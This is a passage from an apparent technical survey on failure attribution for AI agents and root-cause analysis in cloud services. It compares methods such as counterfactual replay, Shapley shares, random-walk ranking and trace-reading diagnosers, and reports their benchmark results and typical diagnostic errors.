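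Rerunning the agent can also make a step look like the cause of the failure when it isn't. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that when the agent repeats an early, irrelevant step, it also remakes every later decision, and may get them right this time. Suppose it also repeats A with probability 0.7, independently of B. Restarting from step 1, where nothing was wrong, then rescues 9% of runs in case one (0.3 × 0.3) and 51% in case two (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). A rule that picks the earliest rescuing step as the cause would therefore pick step 1.

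Shah therefore defines the cause as the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still improves the result. In case one this is A, because the order is lost once the customer has the wrong price. In case two it is B, because the agent could still have left the file alone. Chen and colleagues' inevitability rule gives the same answers. Barke and colleagues word their definition in two ways, and both give A in case one. In case two, the step that made the failure unrecoverable is B, but the first mistake from which the agent never recovered is A.

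These differences affect what people do next. In case two, the obvious lesson is to make backups if the cause is A, and to check before deleting files if it is B. Both are good advice, but a benchmark that accepts only one of these causes gives no credit to a diagnoser that names the other.

### Dividing the blame

An investigator can divide responsibility for a failure among several errors instead of choosing one, usually with the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. To calculate each error's share, the investigator adds the errors one at a time to a flawless run, in every possible order, and averages how much that error adds to the failure.

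In case one, whichever error comes first causes the whole failure, and the other adds nothing. Each error comes first in one of the two orders, so its share is (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2. In case two, whichever error comes second causes the whole failure, so each share is again 1/2, even though case one needs two repairs and case two needs only one.

Shapley shares correct a distortion in single-step tests. As Shah explains, if a failure needs two errors, each error looks fully responsible when the tester keeps the other in place, so the blame adds up to 200%. If the agent also reconsiders the other step, each error can look irrelevant. On a simulated run with two such errors, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45. They add up to about 0.9 rather than 1 because the run would have failed 9% of the time even if the agent had made both decisions again.

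A different measure, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility, distinguishes the two cases. Du and Chen (2026) use it in *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of robots and software agents. An error's degree equals 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before correcting that error prevents the failure. In case one, correcting A prevents the failure only if B is corrected too, so k = 1 and each error has a degree of 1/2. In case two, correcting either error is enough, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. The degrees can add up to more than 1, as they do in case two, because they are not shares of a total.

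Someone who only wants to know what to fix can search for the smallest set of repairs that removes the failure. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) compares this search with other methods on a simulated payment system in which messages arrive late, twice or not at all. In 70 episodes, Sharma planted two faults, each enough on its own to cause the loss, as in case one. Repairing one message at a time never identified the cause. The search for a smallest set and a method based on Shapley values both identified it every time. The search averaged 2.3 replays per episode, while the Shapley method averaged 280.1.

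Sharma tested fixed programs, not language models, so each replay had one definite result. An agent that repeats an error 70% of the time would need many replays where Sharma needed one. Faults like those in case one were uncommon when Sharma did not plant them. No single repair helped at all in 5.6% of the episodes in which faulty messages cost money. That figure comes from one simulator and does not measure the rate for working agents.

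*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) rejects Shapley shares for failed runs on other grounds. Its method divides a reward among agents, and a failed run earns zero, so the credits must add up to zero. This risks penalizing an agent that tried to save the run along with the one that damaged it. The paper instead looks for the first harmful message and credits later messages that help bring the run back on course. Sharma avoids the zero total by dividing the loss rather than the reward.

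### How often experts disagree

Most labels for the cause of a failure come from people reading traces. Three experts labeled the Who&When runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Their initial answers differed in about 20% of cases, which they settled by discussion.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the system had tried several plans in succession, each with its own mistakes. In five, it was unclear which of two cooperating agents was at fault. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. In one trace, the coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, so a label that names only one of them is arbitrary.

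Experts agree more on which agent caused a failure than on which step did. On TraceElephant, before the annotators discussed uncertain cases, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement is higher still on the general kind of failure. Barke and colleagues had three people classify 30 runs into nine categories and report an average kappa, a similar measure, of 0.89. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 0.929 for its own categories on a software engineering benchmark. These studies used different runs and measures, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But the pattern makes sense, since two people who blame neighboring steps may be describing the same misunderstanding.

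One way to avoid disagreement is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* creates 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of successful runs exactly and then injecting errors, so the point where each failure began is known. As a result, the dataset leaves out failures with no clear starting point, such as Ma's web-browsing example.

### Several valid answers

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that disagreement about which steps caused a failure is often legitimate. An expert who expects an agent to search the web first will see an error where the agent starts writing code, while another expert may find that approach acceptable. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps such differences. Three experts independently examined 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, giving a reason and a better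 action for each. Of the steps that anybody marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to 60% of cases. MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can start with those that all three considered wrong.

The figures don't show that all the marked steps were causes. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and In and colleagues deliberately gave them no guiding perspective. A strict expert and a lenient one would produce many steps with only one vote, even if they agreed about the main error. A single vote may also mean that the other two experts missed something or that the one who voted made a mistake.

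Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence that one failure can have several valid answers. They changed instructions or plans at suspected steps and let the system continue. For some failed tasks, any one of several changes led to success, as case two predicts. If either of two corrections would make the run succeed, a benchmark that accepts only the earlier one does so by convention.

A graph can record more of what happened. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, separate anomalies, such as a pointlessly repeated tool call, from errors that helped cause the failure. Each error is a root error, an error that follows from another, or one that makes another worse, and arrows connect the errors to each other and to the failure. In case two, the graph would have arrows from the missing backup and the deletion to the lost file. In case one, it would have the same shape,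 with arrows from the wrong price and the old address to the failed order, so the arrows alone don't show whether both errors were necessary. But the system that builds the graphs also estimates how much fixing each error alone would help, which should be a lot in case two and little in case one.

Yang and colleagues had AI models from two companies draft and challenge the graphs, and kept the 100 of 150 failed runs on which both models finally agreed. They compared the resulting graphs with graphs by human experts and found strong agreement. But the selection removed the most disputed runs, where a graph might have been most useful.

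*DeFA* (2026) builds a graph and then selects one step from it as the cause. In its example, errors lead from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and both DeFA and the benchmark give step 16 as the cause. When several steps pass DeFA's correction test, a model picks one, taking into account how directly each explains the failure, so the earliest is not automatically chosen. A developer who sees only "step 16" would not know about the earlier error at step 12.

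### The step and the condition behind it

The reason an agent took a failing step may lie outside the step itself. In case one, the agent shipped goods to an old address at step 9. Suppose the shipping tool's description specifies "the customer's address", while the database contains both old and current addresses. Step 9 is the failing step, and the ambiguous description is an underlying condition that made it likely. Correcting step 9 sends one parcel to the right place, while rewriting the description might reduce the chance of the mistake from 70% to 5% for each shipment.

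A test that changes only the agent's actions can't identify such a condition. Sharma included a method of this kind in the payment experiments, and it attributed every loss caused by lost or delayed messages to the agent, for a total of $114,383.40. In one episode, a message confirming a customer's payment never arrived, and the merchant lost $28. The method attributed the loss to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the first step, when the agent had no evidence of payment. Sharma notes that this outcome was certain in advance because the method could not represent a missing message, so the experiment measured only how expensive that omission was.

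Some replay methods can change more than actions. Shah's program can also replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or substitute another model. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, varies the model, its instructions and the tool's specification separately where feasible. If it can't isolate the cause, it records "multi-cause or unknown". It also doesn't attribute a failure to a recent change in the instructions just because the two coincided. This caution is meant to avoid training a model to work around a broken tool.

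Underlying conditions contribute to many failures. Huo and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems, in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. In the runs that Barke and colleagues labeled, incomplete information about what the user wanted accounted for a third of 39 failures in a retail customer-service test. Among 42 failed runs of an agent that investigates cloud incidents, 14.3% failed because of a connection problem or similar system fault. But each run received only one category, so if an agent misread a tool result because it was unclear, the label may cover only the misreading.

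Testing a condition usually takes more than one run. If the agent ships to the old address 70% of the time with the ambiguous description, it still gets the address right 30% of the time, so one correct delivery after the rewrite is weak evidence that the description caused the error. An investigator would need to run many orders through the agent with each version of the description and compare how often it uses the old address.

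## Finding faults in cloud services

People who label the causes of agent failures often disagree, and usually no independent record shows who is right. Engineers who run cloud services have worked on a similar problem for longer. Their diagnostic methods are easier to test, because a researcher can break one part of a test system on purpose and check whether a method finds it. This work belongs to AIOps, the use of machine learning to detect, diagnose and repair faults in computing services. The part of AIOps closest to an agent's diagnosis is fault localization, which means finding the component where a fault began rather than the components that show its symptoms.

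### What goes in and what comes out

A large website usually consists of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. When the site slows down or fails, a diagnoser can draw on four kinds of data:

- Metrics are regular measurements, such as processor load, memory use, response time and error rate.
- Logs are the timestamped messages that each program writes.
- Request traces show the path of one customer's request through the services and how long each call took. An agent's trace, by contrast, records the agent's own work.
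- A dependency map shows which service calls which, and often which machine each one runs on.

The output is usually a ranked list of suspected components. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) define a full answer as a component, a fault type and a time, such as "payment service, processor overload, 14:02". In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) replace the time with the path along which the fault spread.

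Most methods start by scoring how abnormal each metric looks. A standard score is

z = |v − μ| / σ

where v is the value during the incident, and μ and σ are the metric's average and standard deviation in normal operation. A score above 3 usually counts as abnormal.

Symptoms spread from a faulty service to the services that call it, because they can't finish their work until it replies. In an online shop that Lee and colleagues use as an example, a slow shipping service also slows the checkout and then the front end, the part customers see.

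### A payment fault that looks like a front-end fault

Suppose a shop has three services. The front end calls a catalog service to show products and a payment service to charge customers. A background job then overloads the payment service's processor. Payments still go through, but they take 2.4 seconds on average. The front end stops waiting after two seconds and shows the customer an error.

| Service | Metric | Normal value | During the incident | Score (z) |
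|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Errors per minute | 2 ± 1 | 62 | 60 |
| Payment | Response time | 400 ± 200 ms | 2,400 ms | 10 |
| Catalog | Response time | 50 ± 2 ms | 52 ms | 1 |

The front end has by far the highest score, although nothing is wrong with it. Its errors are normally so rare and steady that a modest number looks extreme. The payment service is at fault, but it has a much lower score because payment times normally vary a lot, and it records no errors. An engineer who trusted the ranking would restart the front end, and customers would keep seeing errors.

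### Ranking by random walk

One remedy is to combine the scores with the dependency map. A random walk starts at the front end, where the alarm went off, and moves from each service to one that it calls, favoring more abnormal services and occasionally returning to the start. The method ranks services by how often the walk visits them, much as PageRank ranks web pages.

Suppose the walker returns to the front end with probability 0.2 at every step. Otherwise it goes from the front end to payment or catalog in proportion to their scores, 10 to 1, and stays there because neither service calls another. In the long run, the shares of time at the front end (f), payment (p) and catalog (c) satisfy

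f = 0.2
p = 0.8 × (10/11 × f + p)
c = 0.8 × (1/11 × f + c)

so p is about 0.73 and c about 0.07. Payment now comes first, even though its score is only a sixth of the front end's.

This simple walk fails when the front end is at fault. If payment and catalog both score 1, each gets 40% of the walker's time and the front end gets 20%. Letting the walker stay at any service that looks more abnormal than the services it calls could help, but it would also keep the walker at the front end in the payment example, since 60 is more than 10. The map shows where a fault could have come from, but the method still needs scores that are comparable across services.

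Some faults also leave no abnormal calls to follow. Two services on one overloaded machine can slow each other down without ever communicating. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose inventory service became unreachable because of a configuration fault. The cart service's calls to it failed, but the inventory service recorded no errors because no requests arrived. mABC, a diagnosis agent that follows the chain of calls down from the alarm, stopped at the cart because it examined only the calls that each service received. Two statistical methods looked only for metrics that rise, so the collapse in inventory requests ranked second to last among 373 metrics. The cart's log pointed to the inventory service, with hundreds of lines recording that it had refused a connection.

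### Learning the map from metrics

When no reliable map exists, causal discovery tries to infer one from the metrics. One family of methods starts by linking every pair of metrics, then removes a link if the two metrics are unrelated once a third is held constant. In the shop, processor load on the payment server and errors at the front end rise together. But among minutes with the same payment response time, load and errors are unrelated, so the method removes the direct link and keeps a chain from load to response time to errors.

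The direction of the arrows is harder to determine. The same pattern would appear if the chain ran backwards, from errors to load. Timing can help, because a cause comes before its effect, but monitoring may detect the effect first. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) show that detection delays differ between sensors, so alarms may not go off in the order the components failed.

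Learned maps have done poorly in practice. Muhammad and colleagues tested them on industrial systems such as water treatment plants and found that they never clearly beat the best simple statistic, even when the method learned from several days of normal data or chose from a short list that included the true cause. Bi and colleagues compared methods on 90 cloud failures. RCD, a causal discovery method, ranked the right component first in 5.9% of them, barely better than random guessing at 5.5%. NSigma, which ranks metrics by how far they rise, did so in 38.9%.

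Muhammad and colleagues also found that the true cause is easier to narrow down in the usual cloud benchmarks than in industrial ones. The 15 metrics with the largest deviations included it in 98–100% of cloud cases, but in only 35–64% of industrial cases. Researchers who inject a fault into a cloud service typically overload it, which sends its own metrics far above normal. In a water plant, a valve can stick in a position that looks normal, so only its effects stand out.

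### Agents that query the data

Language models made a more flexible approach possible, in which an agent reads the evidence, forms a hypothesis and decides what to look up next. *RCAgent* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) described an early agent of this kind, which Alibaba Cloud added to the diagnosis process of one of its data-processing platforms. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Bhave, 2024) evaluated an agent with search tools on production incidents at a large IT company. Giving the agent the discussions attached to incident reports did not significantly improve its performance.

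OpenRCA, a benchmark from 2025, made such agents easier to compare. It contains 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, with 68 GB of data, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). For each question, the agent is given a 30-minute period and must identify some combination of the component, the reason and the time. An answer counts only if every requested part is right. OpenRCA's own agent, RCA-Agent, has a planner that sends instructions to an executor, which writes and runs Python code on the data. Wang, Qin and colleagues report in *EviRCA* (2026) that the best model in the original OpenRCA study solved 11.3% of the cases.

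Scores have risen considerably since then. EviRCA uses ordinary code to turn the raw data into short "evidence cards", each describing one abnormal component, and a model reasons only about the cards. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents OpsHarness, which adds notes and tools drawn from earlier incidents on the same system to a general coding agent.

| Method | Model | Cases tested | Fully correct |
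|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent | Best in the original study | Original benchmark | 11.3% |
| EviRCA | Two newer models | All three systems | 40.6% and 43.9% |
| RCA-Agent | GPT-5.5 | Latest 20% from each system | 31.8% |
| Codex alone | GPT-5.5 | Latest 20% from each system | 44.9% |
| OpsHarness | GPT-5.5 | Latest 20% from each system | 58.0% |

The last three rows are averages across the three systems. OpsHarness has the highest average, but it scored 72.7% on the telecom system, 64.2% on the bank and only 37.1% on the market. The telecom figure comes from only about ten cases. OpsHarness had practiced on the earlier 80% of cases and was shown the correct answers afterwards. That is realistic for a company whose incidents recur, but it means the score can't be compared with EviRCA's.

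A newer model alone does not explain the improvement. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a single prompt listing anomalies that an older program had selected, the models solved only 10.5% and 10.6% of OpenRCA cases, respectively. The models could not look at anything the program had left out or check whether a listed anomaly was normal for that system.

Bi and colleagues tested directly whether agents do better when they choose what to look at. Their 90 cases come from eight public datasets, and a method only has to name the faulty component, so the scores are higher than on OpenRCA. Three simple harnesses, including Codex, ranked the right component first in 65–77% of cases on average across three mid-tier models. Five agents designed for cloud diagnosis did so in 16–53%. Codex reached 88.9% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and a high reasoning setting.

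In the inventory case, one of the specialized agents followed a written procedure that had no step for reading logs, so it never saw the refused connections. Codex found them with a few commands of its own. The missing step explains this one failure, but Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether removing the fixed steps would improve an agent. They also had to rebuild three of the five specialized agents from descriptions in papers.

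### Correct answers with missing links

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, tested whether agents that named the right service also understood how the fault had spread. They ran ten combinations of harness and model on the same 500 failures of a train-ticket system, for 5,000 investigations. For each failure, they mapped the true path from the faulty service to the alarm, using the record of the injected fault and the data from before and after it. Two reviewers checked every map.

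The agents named the right service in 42.6% to 90.0% of cases, depending on the combination. As in Bi's comparison, general-purpose agents did better than those built for cloud diagnosis. Lu and colleagues then used F1 to score the agents' accounts of the path. F1 combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that the agent reports, and a perfect account scores 1. Even when the agents named the right service, no combination averaged more than 0.67. The agents were better at listing the affected services, with averages of up to 0.83.

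A stronger model did not close this gap. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the score for links in correct investigations rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. In the shop example, an agent might correctly blame the payment service but report that the catalog had passed the fault on to the front end. An engineer could still fix the payment server, but might also waste time on the catalog or miss that the two-second limit had turned slow payments into errors.

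Two other benchmarks show a similar gap. Lu and colleagues report scores of 76.0% for naming a correct service and 61.5% for following a verified path on OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to OpenRCA that labels the steps along which a fault spread. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases, each with a list of the evidence needed to confirm the cause. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of that evidence in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but others may have rested on sound shortcuts, since experienced engineers don't always check every step either.

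### How agents reach the wrong service

The agents often consider the true cause and then reject it. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) reports that a Qwen model had considered the true cause in 84–95% of the investigations where it named the wrong one. It tended to mistake an affected service for the source, as in the front-end error from the shop example. Wang and colleagues likewise found that EviRCA's main difficulty was judging evidence rather than finding it.

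Lee and colleagues examined this in a small model, Qwen3-4B. They ran it eight times on each of 80 bank incidents from OpenRCA and labeled the 640 answers with the help of a larger model. In every run, the small model compared several components and discussed how the fault could have spread. But in 76% of the runs it justified its choice by a large anomaly score, and in 68% its answer did not match its own analysis of the spread. In one run it wrote that the problem might have started upstream of the bank's application servers, then named one of those servers as the cause because of its high memory use.

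The scores were also poor evidence. The true cause was among the listed components in 99% of incidents but had the highest score in only 8%. One memory metric rises and falls every five minutes as the software clears unused data, and the program flagged it as abnormal in 97% of fault-free periods. The program had compared each period with only the few minutes before it. When Lee and colleagues used the whole fault-free record for comparison instead, false alarms fell to 4%.

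Showing the model a solved example from another incident raised its accuracy from 16% to 56% when both incidents had the same faulty component, but only to 21% when Lee and colleagues hid the component names. When the incidents had different causes, accuracy fell to 9%, and 44% of the answers repeated the component from the example. The model had mostly copied the earlier answer instead of learning how to investigate. An agent that stores lessons from its own failures could make the same mistake.

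Larger models also fail in recurring ways. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five models on all of OpenRCA, for a total of 1,675 runs, and sorted the failures into 12 types. The most common included misreporting the data and leaving the search incomplete. These occurred in both weaker and stronger models, and changing the prompt did not fix them. Richer messages between the cooperating agents reduced communication failures by up to 15 percentage points.

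Kim and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the agents' shared architecture. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but models can also share weaknesses, and a study of one architecture can't separate the two explanations. Lu and colleagues, who varied both the harness and the model, found that an agent's typical mistakes depended more on its harness than on which of two models it used. Still, a better model clearly improved accuracy in their study and in Bi's.

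Lu and colleagues group the mistakes they found into evidence the agent never collected, evidence it misread, and conclusions it drew without evidence. The proportions differed between models in the same harness. In 63.5% of 104 failed runs with Qwen, the agent never checked a named component's resources, such as its processor or memory. In 86% of 50 failed runs with Sonnet, the agent misread what a measurement meant, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it. Both models sometimes treated a service's silence as a sign that it was healthy, which is how an agent would miss the unreachable inventory service.

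DiagGuard is a prototype that adds checks to an existing agent, and it has no access to the correct answer. It first gives the agent a profile of the data it could examine. It also has the agent audit its approach before starting, and compare its draft conclusion with the evidence before answering.

Accuracy rose with DiagGuard in all 14 configurations tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. The smallest and largest gains both come from a set of 57 incidents, where 3.5 points is two incidents, and the agent with the largest gain started at 3.5% accuracy. Results from another benchmark, with 400 incidents, are more reliable. Across five repetitions, accuracy there was 43.5% without DiagGuard and 52.5% with it, though the agent used 1.8 times as many tokens. DiagGuard led agents to collect more of the necessary evidence, but did not significantly reduce how often they misinterpreted measurements.

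### Results from production

Meta has published one of the more detailed evaluations of a diagnosis agent in use. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has assisted with several thousand incidents in the company's recommendation and ranking systems. A lead agent assigns questions to several worker agents, which follow diagnostic procedures written by the engineers who are responsible for each service. The lead agent can change the plan as evidence arrives. Diviner advises the engineers, who decide what to change.

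Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the incidents Meta could score, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It typically took about 15 minutes. A model scored each investigation by comparing it with the cause that engineers later established, and two experts checked a sample. Meta left out incidents without enough reviewed evidence, so the figures may not apply to the most obscure failures.

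The agent was exactly right in 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network incidents but only 25% of those caused by product experiments. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the difference to missing data. To trace an incident to an experiment, an agent needs a record of who received which version and when, and a more capable model can't reconstruct a record that nobody kept.

Meta's 45% is well below the 88.9% in Bi's test, but Diviner has to explain the mechanism, while Bi's agents only had to name the component. Bi's benchmark is also cleaner, because Bi and colleagues rejected 194 of the 542 published cases they screened. The rejected cases include 56 in which neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault, and engineers on call can't discard an incident for that reason.

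Incidents in which engineers used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. The comparison was not randomized, so these incidents may have been easier or their teams better staffed. Where nobody had written special procedures for the agent, the reduction was only 0–10%. A controlled test on past incidents gives better evidence for Diviner's harness. With the same Claude model, the harness raised the score for exact causes by 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20) and halved the average time.

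Expert knowledge seems to help when the agent can depart from it. Diviner's procedures guide an agent that can still change its plan, and OpsHarness also offers its stored knowledge to a general agent. Bi's specialized agents had to follow fixed steps, which may explain why Bi found that simple harnesses do best.

Diviner also has a strict rule about missing evidence. If a search of the right logs for the right period finds no errors, the agent may count that against a hypothesis. If a search times out or the agent lacks permission, the agent may not count the result for or against the hypothesis. Without this rule, an agent could rule out the payment service as the cause just because the system that stores that service's logs was down.

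People make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who saw active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The real cause was a program elsewhere whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting it ended the incident. The engineer wrote down that session counts vary with load, and six days later solved a similar incident much faster.

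Published incident reports also provide examples of real failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer the cause of an incident from the text of reports by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. Engineers wrote these reports after solving the incidents, so the researchers had to remove sentences that revealed the cause.

### Applying these methods to an agent's own failures

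All of these studies test how well a model interprets evidence about another system's failure. They don't show whether the same model would be more or less accurate about its own failure in the conversation where it happened, or how well a fresh copy of the model would diagnose that failure.

Several of these methods also apply when agents diagnose their own failures. The step where an agent's run visibly fails is often showing an error that began earlier, much as a shop's front end can show an error from a service behind it, so a diagnoser should look for earlier steps that could have produced the error. It should also compare the failed run with successful ones. If a tool returns the same warning in 97% of successful runs, the warning is unlikely to explain the failure. A log search that times out provides as little evidence about an agent's own failure as it does about a payment service's.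 And since a model can analyze the evidence correctly and then reach a conclusion that ignores the analysis, someone should check the conclusion against the analysis before acting on it.

The dependency map is much harder to transfer to agents. The front end reaches the payment service through a call that software can record, while an agent's steps influence one another through text. Suppose a coding agent reads a comment at step 3 saying that customer files are small. At step 20 it summarizes its work and mentions "modest data volumes", and at step 31 it writes a function that is too slow for large files. No recorded call connects step 3 to step 31, and a search for the original words would miss the summary. A cautious investigator could assume that each step depends on everything in the model's context, but then almost any earlier step could be the cause, and the map no longer narrows the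 search.

Failures with known causes are also scarcer for agents than for cloud services. A researcher who overloads a payment server knows what failed and when. Researchers can insert an error into an agent's run too, but the agent may notice it and recover, and an inserted error may be more obvious than the ones agents make themselves. No measurement rises above its normal level when an agent misunderstands an instruction, as processor load does when a server is overloaded.

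*A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) therefore argues that diagnosing AI agents requires analyzing meaning and logic as well as system metrics. It proposes that agents record their internal state at every step. Such a record could preserve the assumption about small files and show the link from step 3 to step 31. But if the model writes the record itself, it may omit the assumption that mattered or give a reason that did not determine what it did.

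## Locating the failing step from the trace

An agent can misread something early and fail many steps later, without any recorded call linking the misreading to the failure. Most failure attribution methods therefore have a language model read the finished trace, without running the agent again. This model is either a new instance of the agent's model or a different model.

### Three ways to read a trace

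*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of reading the 184 failed runs in the Who&When benchmark. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for the task, and these traces have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps.

The simplest way to locate the failing step is to give a model the task and the whole trace, and ask which agent and step caused the failure. This takes little compute, and the input includes how the run ended, but the model has to pick one step out of a very long text.

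In the second method, the model reads the trace one step at a time and judges after each step whether a mistake has just occurred. The search stops at the first step it flags. The model has less to consider at once, but it judges each step without knowing what came later, and a single false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has only a 23% chance of getting past 29 correct steps to reach a mistake at step 30.

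In binary search, the model judges which half of the trace contains the mistake, discards the other half, and repeats until one step remains. A 32-step trace takes five judgments. If each judgment is correct 80% of the time, the model finds the right step in only 33% of cases, because it can't recover from a wrong one. It also loses any context in the discarded half.

Zhang and colleagues ran each procedure with GPT-4o, both with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. The table shows the average of the two settings.

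| Procedure | Right agent | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces | Tokens per long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% | none |

In the best results for 2025, whole-trace reading named the correct agent 53.5% of the time, and step-by-step reading named the correct step 14.2% of the time, an average over short and long traces. On short traces, whole-trace reading found the step less often than random guessing would. On traces of more than 90 steps, all three procedures scored close to zero. The diagnoser and the agents in the short runs both used GPT-4o, so on those runs the diagnoser was roughly a fresh copy of the agents' model.

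Even these weak procedures had some uses. Whole-trace reading came within five steps of the labeled step in 43.1% of the long traces. All three procedures also identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures overall, as the experts did. A developer with dozens of failed runs could use such totals to decide which agent to improve, without relying on the diagnosis of any single run.

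### Why the symptom gets the blame

The step where an error appears is usually easier to notice than the step that caused it. In *AGENTTRACE*, Wang (2026) planted one bug in each of 550 invented runs and asked GPT-4 for the earliest step that had led to the error. GPT-4 was wrong in 173 runs. In 82 of these (47.4%), it named the step where the error appeared. In another 45 it missed by one step, and in 31 it chose a step between the cause and the point where the error appeared.

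In one run, a team of agents was writing a function to calculate averages. At step 3, the coding agent typed one equals sign where Python requires two. A reviewing agent approved the code at step 4, and at step 5 the program stopped with a syntax error. GPT-4 attributed the failure to step 5, where another agent had only run the tests.

Wang's prompt may have encouraged this kind of mistake, because it told GPT-4 which step had failed and allowed only a step number as the answer, leaving no room for reasoning. But a newer model has a similar tendency. In *DIAGNOSING WITH INSIGHTS*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran their diagnosis system, AgentScope, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 often picked a later step in the same chain of errors, such as submitting the wrong answer, while GPT-4o agreed more often with the benchmark's earlier step. GPT-5.1 is generally the stronger model, but it was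 not consistently more accurate. Some of its answers are defensible, because AgentScope's task is to find the failure that best explains the outcome, which need not be the first one.

Early causes are especially hard to find. On Magentic-One runs in the TraceElephant benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that a diagnoser named the right step in 8% of cases when the cause lay in the first third of the trace, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An agent that divides a task badly at the start may seem to work sensibly until a search stalls 20 steps later. When an error comes late, the evidence against it is often close by in the trace, such as a web page that contradicts the answer.

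### What a trace of outputs leaves out

Many traces contain only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues also recorded what each agent received at every step, including its instructions, the part of the conversation it could see and its tool results. They added a description of the system and its agents. They then removed parts of this record to see how much a diagnoser depended on those parts.

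| Record available to the diagnoser | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system description | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because an output alone can't show where a mistake came from. Suppose an agent writes in a report that a shop received 42 orders, when the true number is 24. If the agent's input contained 24, the agent copied the number wrongly. If the input already contained 42, the error came from an earlier step. With the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning, the outputs alone would have shown only that the agent seemed forgetful, while the inputs would have shown that the reasoning was missing.

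Harness builders can therefore make later diagnosis easier by saving the exact text the model receives at each step. But fuller traces are longer, which may change the best way to read them. With the full record, whole-trace reading found 28.1% of failing steps and step-by-step reading found 16.7%, the reverse of the 2025 ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts eventually grew too long for the model to use well.

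### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx, the diagnosis system by Barke and colleagues, collects specific violations before using a model to identify the cause. Its inputs are the trace, the descriptions of the agent's tools and, where one exists, the written policy the agent should follow. A language model turns these into constraints, each with a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step must pass.

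Some constraints apply to the whole run, such as a rule that the agent must confirm an order number before canceling the order. Others depend on earlier steps. In one customer-service run, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that recounted the options in the tool's result, and found that the count did not match the agent's. Ordinary code can check a count like this, while a model checks constraints that require judgment. AgentRx lists each violation with its step and the evidence. A model then uses the list and the trace to choose the decisive step, and may overrule the list.

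Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx, running on GPT-5, with GPT-5 reading the trace without the list of violations or a checklist of failure types.

| Runs | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Mixed tasks from two earlier benchmarks | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Cloud incidents | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The cloud scores are high partly because those traces typically have only three steps. On those traces, the checklist did slightly better without the violations. The gain was largest in customer service, where AgentRx had a written policy to draw on, which it lacked for Magentic-One and the cloud incidents. The cheaper version of AgentRx, which generates all its constraints at once, costs about 18 cents per trace, compared with 5 cents for GPT-5 alone.

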